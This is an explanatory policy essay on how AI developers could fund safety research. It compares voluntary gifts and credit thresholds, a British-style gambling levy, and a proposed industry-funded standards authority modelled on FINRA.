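Published ratios only help if people have some idea of what a respectable ratio is. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research should be comparable in scale to research on making AI more capable, whereas by one estimate only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

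No leading developer appears to have adopted the target. OpenAI had come closest the year before, when it promised 20% of its computing power, but it reportedly didn't keep that promise. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the leading companies provide "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", but he gave no percentage.

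A third of OpenAI's 2025 research budget would be about $6.4 billion, nearly 180 times the Alignment Project's funding. Outside researchers couldn't use anywhere near that much, but under the proposal they wouldn't have to, because a company's own safety work would count towards the share.

The proposal's biggest problem is that safety and capabilities research overlap, so a company could get much closer to a third of the budget by relabelling work it already does, such as training models with human feedback. A share of the budget is also an odd measure because so much of the money goes on computing, while some of the most useful safety research, including much of what the Alignment Project funds, needs people more than computing power.

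A target for gifts to outside funds would be harder to fudge because the money has to leave the company. It could also be far lower. At 0.1% of its 2025 research spending, OpenAI would give $19.2 million a year, two and a half times its single grant. That would pay for about 32 average Alignment Project grants, enough to fund more than three-quarters of the 41 shortlisted proposals that the Institute turned down. At 0.1% of its total spending, OpenAI would give $34 million, enough to fund all 41 with about $9 million left over.

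Companies may treat a low target as the full extent of their duty. A developer that gave exactly 0.1% could call itself a leader in safety funding and spend the rest however it liked.

### Withholding praise below a threshold

A target has little effect if companies that miss it get the same praise as those that meet it. Ministers, officials and the organisations that rate AI companies could agree to credit a gift only if it exceeded a stated share of the giver's research spending. The fund would still accept smaller gifts, but the givers would get no headlines or thanks from ministers.

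A flat reward for being listed encourages companies to give the minimum, and this remedy would raise the minimum. In the earlier invented example, a company gave $1 million for a listing worth $20 million. Suppose the company had OpenAI's research budget and the threshold were 0.1% of that budget. It would have to give $19.2 million and would still be $0.8 million ahead, so it would still have a reason to give.

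At a threshold of 0.2%, however, the developer would have to give $38.4 million for credit worth $20 million, so it would give nothing and the fund would lose even the original $1 million. Nobody knows what a place on the list is worth to a developer, so whoever sets the threshold is guessing. Several levels of recognition would be safer than one, because a company that found the top level too expensive could still aim for the next.

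A percentage threshold could also give credit for a small contribution and deny it for a larger one. For illustration, if Anthropic gave $1.25 million to the AI Safety Fund in 2023, that was 0.2% of its spending and would meet a 0.1% threshold. OpenAI's grant was six times as large but would fall short. This is fair if credit should reward sacrifice, but not if it should reward the research that the money buys.

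The bigger obstacle is that ministers also benefit from announcing a gift, so they have little reason to point out that the donor could have afforded more. Companies can also gain standing without paying anything. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles launched a set of AI principles that they had helped to write. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation. A developer denied credit for a small grant might reasonably decide to send an executive to an event like this instead.

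### The British gambling levy

A levy avoids the problem of outsized credit by requiring every company to pay. Britain recently replaced voluntary payments with a levy in another industry whose products can harm people, so its experience is a useful test of this approach.

The Gambling Act of 2005 gave ministers the power to charge gambling companies for research, prevention and treatment. For nearly twenty years they relied on voluntary payments instead. Companies had to contribute something as a condition of their licences, but the rules set no minimum, and the government later complained that some paid as little as £1 a year. Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, and came mainly from a few large companies.

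Under political pressure, the biggest gambling companies promised in 2019 to increase their voluntary payments, and by 2023–24 GambleAware was receiving about £50 million a year. The government objected that companies contributed unequally, that the charities couldn't count on the income from year to year, and that many people didn't trust research and treatment paid for by voluntary industry donations. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking GambleAware's money, partly because some patients were uncomfortable using services the industry paid for.

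Since April 2025, companies have paid a levy on their gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus what they win back. Online companies pay 1.1%, betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and smaller sectors such as bingo and lotteries pay less, down to 0.1%. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, twice what GambleAware had been receiving. That is about 0.6% of the whole industry's £17.5 billion yield (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*).

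Half the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The research share, about £20 million a year, goes through UK Research and Innovation, which also contributes to the Alignment Project. About every 16 months, the levy provides as much for British gambling research as the Alignment Project has raised from all its donors.

The change has had drawbacks. GambleAware began winding itself up once the levy replaced its income, and charities that had relied on it had to seek money from new public bodies. Gambling companies that break the rules often agree settlements with the regulator, the Gambling Commission, and part of that money used to support work on gambling harm. In July 2026, according to PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026), the Commission decided to send it to the government's general account to avoid duplicating what the levy funds. A levy therefore adds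 less money than it raises, because it replaces some earlier funding.

### What a levy on AI developers would change

The table applies three of the gambling rates to the two developers whose revenue is public. Anthropic's figure is double its revenue for the first half of 2026.

| Rate | OpenAI, 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion | Anthropic, $32.6 billion a year | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $13 million | $33 million | $46 million |
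| 0.5% | $65 million | $163 million | $228 million |
| 1.1% | $144 million | $358 million | $502 million |

Even the lowest rate would raise more from two companies in one year than the Alignment Project's $36 million. These figures assume a levy on worldwide revenue, but a British levy would probably apply only to sales to British customers. If Britain accounted for 5% of OpenAI's revenue, which is a guess, the top rate would raise $7.2 million from the company. That is slightly less than OpenAI gave voluntarily, but the levy would be collected every year and grow with sales.

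A levy would also cover developers that have stayed out of the joint funds, including Meta and xAI. Most importantly, it would fund the research without earning companies public credit, because people don't thank a company for paying a tax.

Under a levy, the funds would lose some things that only developers can supply. A levy brings in money, but testing the newest models also requires access to them and often help from the engineers who built them. Companies that had paid a levy might feel they had done their part. A law could require them to give access too, but it would be harder to make them cooperate willingly.

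A levy is also slow to introduce. Britain took two decades to use a power that was already law, and no equivalent power exists for AI. Kitson (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, that the US Congress was unlikely to regulate AI before the end of the year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the Democrats' midterm victories had since made safety legislation more likely. The priorities it listed from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not include a levy. They were risk assessments, outside evaluators inside companies and a government power to halt development.

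Where the money goes matters as much as where it comes from. The obvious recipient in the United States would be the government's AI testing centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI alone would more than double the centre's funding. But according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Removing the companies' names from the money wouldn't make research independent if a body like that handled the funds. Britain has a better model, using a research council to distribute the gambling money.

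### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest proposal for industry money would pay for rules and testing as well as research. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the federal government oversees. The body would test the most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. He expected the funding to be "substantial" and to come mostly from industry.

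Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start. Industry funding clearly appeals to a government that doesn't want to spend money or issue licences. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) explained why FINRA is a worrying precedent. A former FINRA head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could publicly label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none, although a consulting firm's analysis found at least 13 that deserved the label.

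*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the plan no longer included the federal oversight the three companies had wanted, because a draft executive order had not won enough support within the administration. The companies then planned to launch the authority themselves by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce the standards.

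According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays the original report in Chinese, the working group hadn't decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Elizabeth Barnes, whose organisation, METR, refuses AI companies' money. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

Hassabis's plan to designate some companies "Frontier Labs" raises the same question as joint safety funds, with more at stake. He wrote that the title would carry "significant prestige". A company would earn it by building a model that scored high enough on capability benchmarks, regardless of how much the company paid or its safety record. The company could also tell lawmakers that it had met the standards of an independent-sounding authority, which would be much more useful than telling them it had given a grant to mathematicians.

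Some of the remedies for joint funds would work here too. The body could set fees at a fixed percentage of revenue, in effect a private levy, and publish them. That would stop a large company from buying influence with an unusually generous payment or gaining membership with a token one. It wouldn't solve FINRA's problem, because a regulator funded entirely by a few companies has reason to keep them happy however it sets their fees. With three founders, each would matter far more to the budget than any single brokerage does to FINRA's.

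Competitors and officials have other objections. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of the developers' requests for exemptions from competition law. One person who had worked with the previous industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and made the ethics-washing charge, observing that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

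Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory, with independent audits. His condition would be a good test of the new authority, because a founder that wanted binding rules should be willing to set a date for them.

By early December 2026 the three companies had announced neither a launch nor a budget. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the signatories of the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the committee that will judge their compliance should meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the authority that is supposed to certify them exists.
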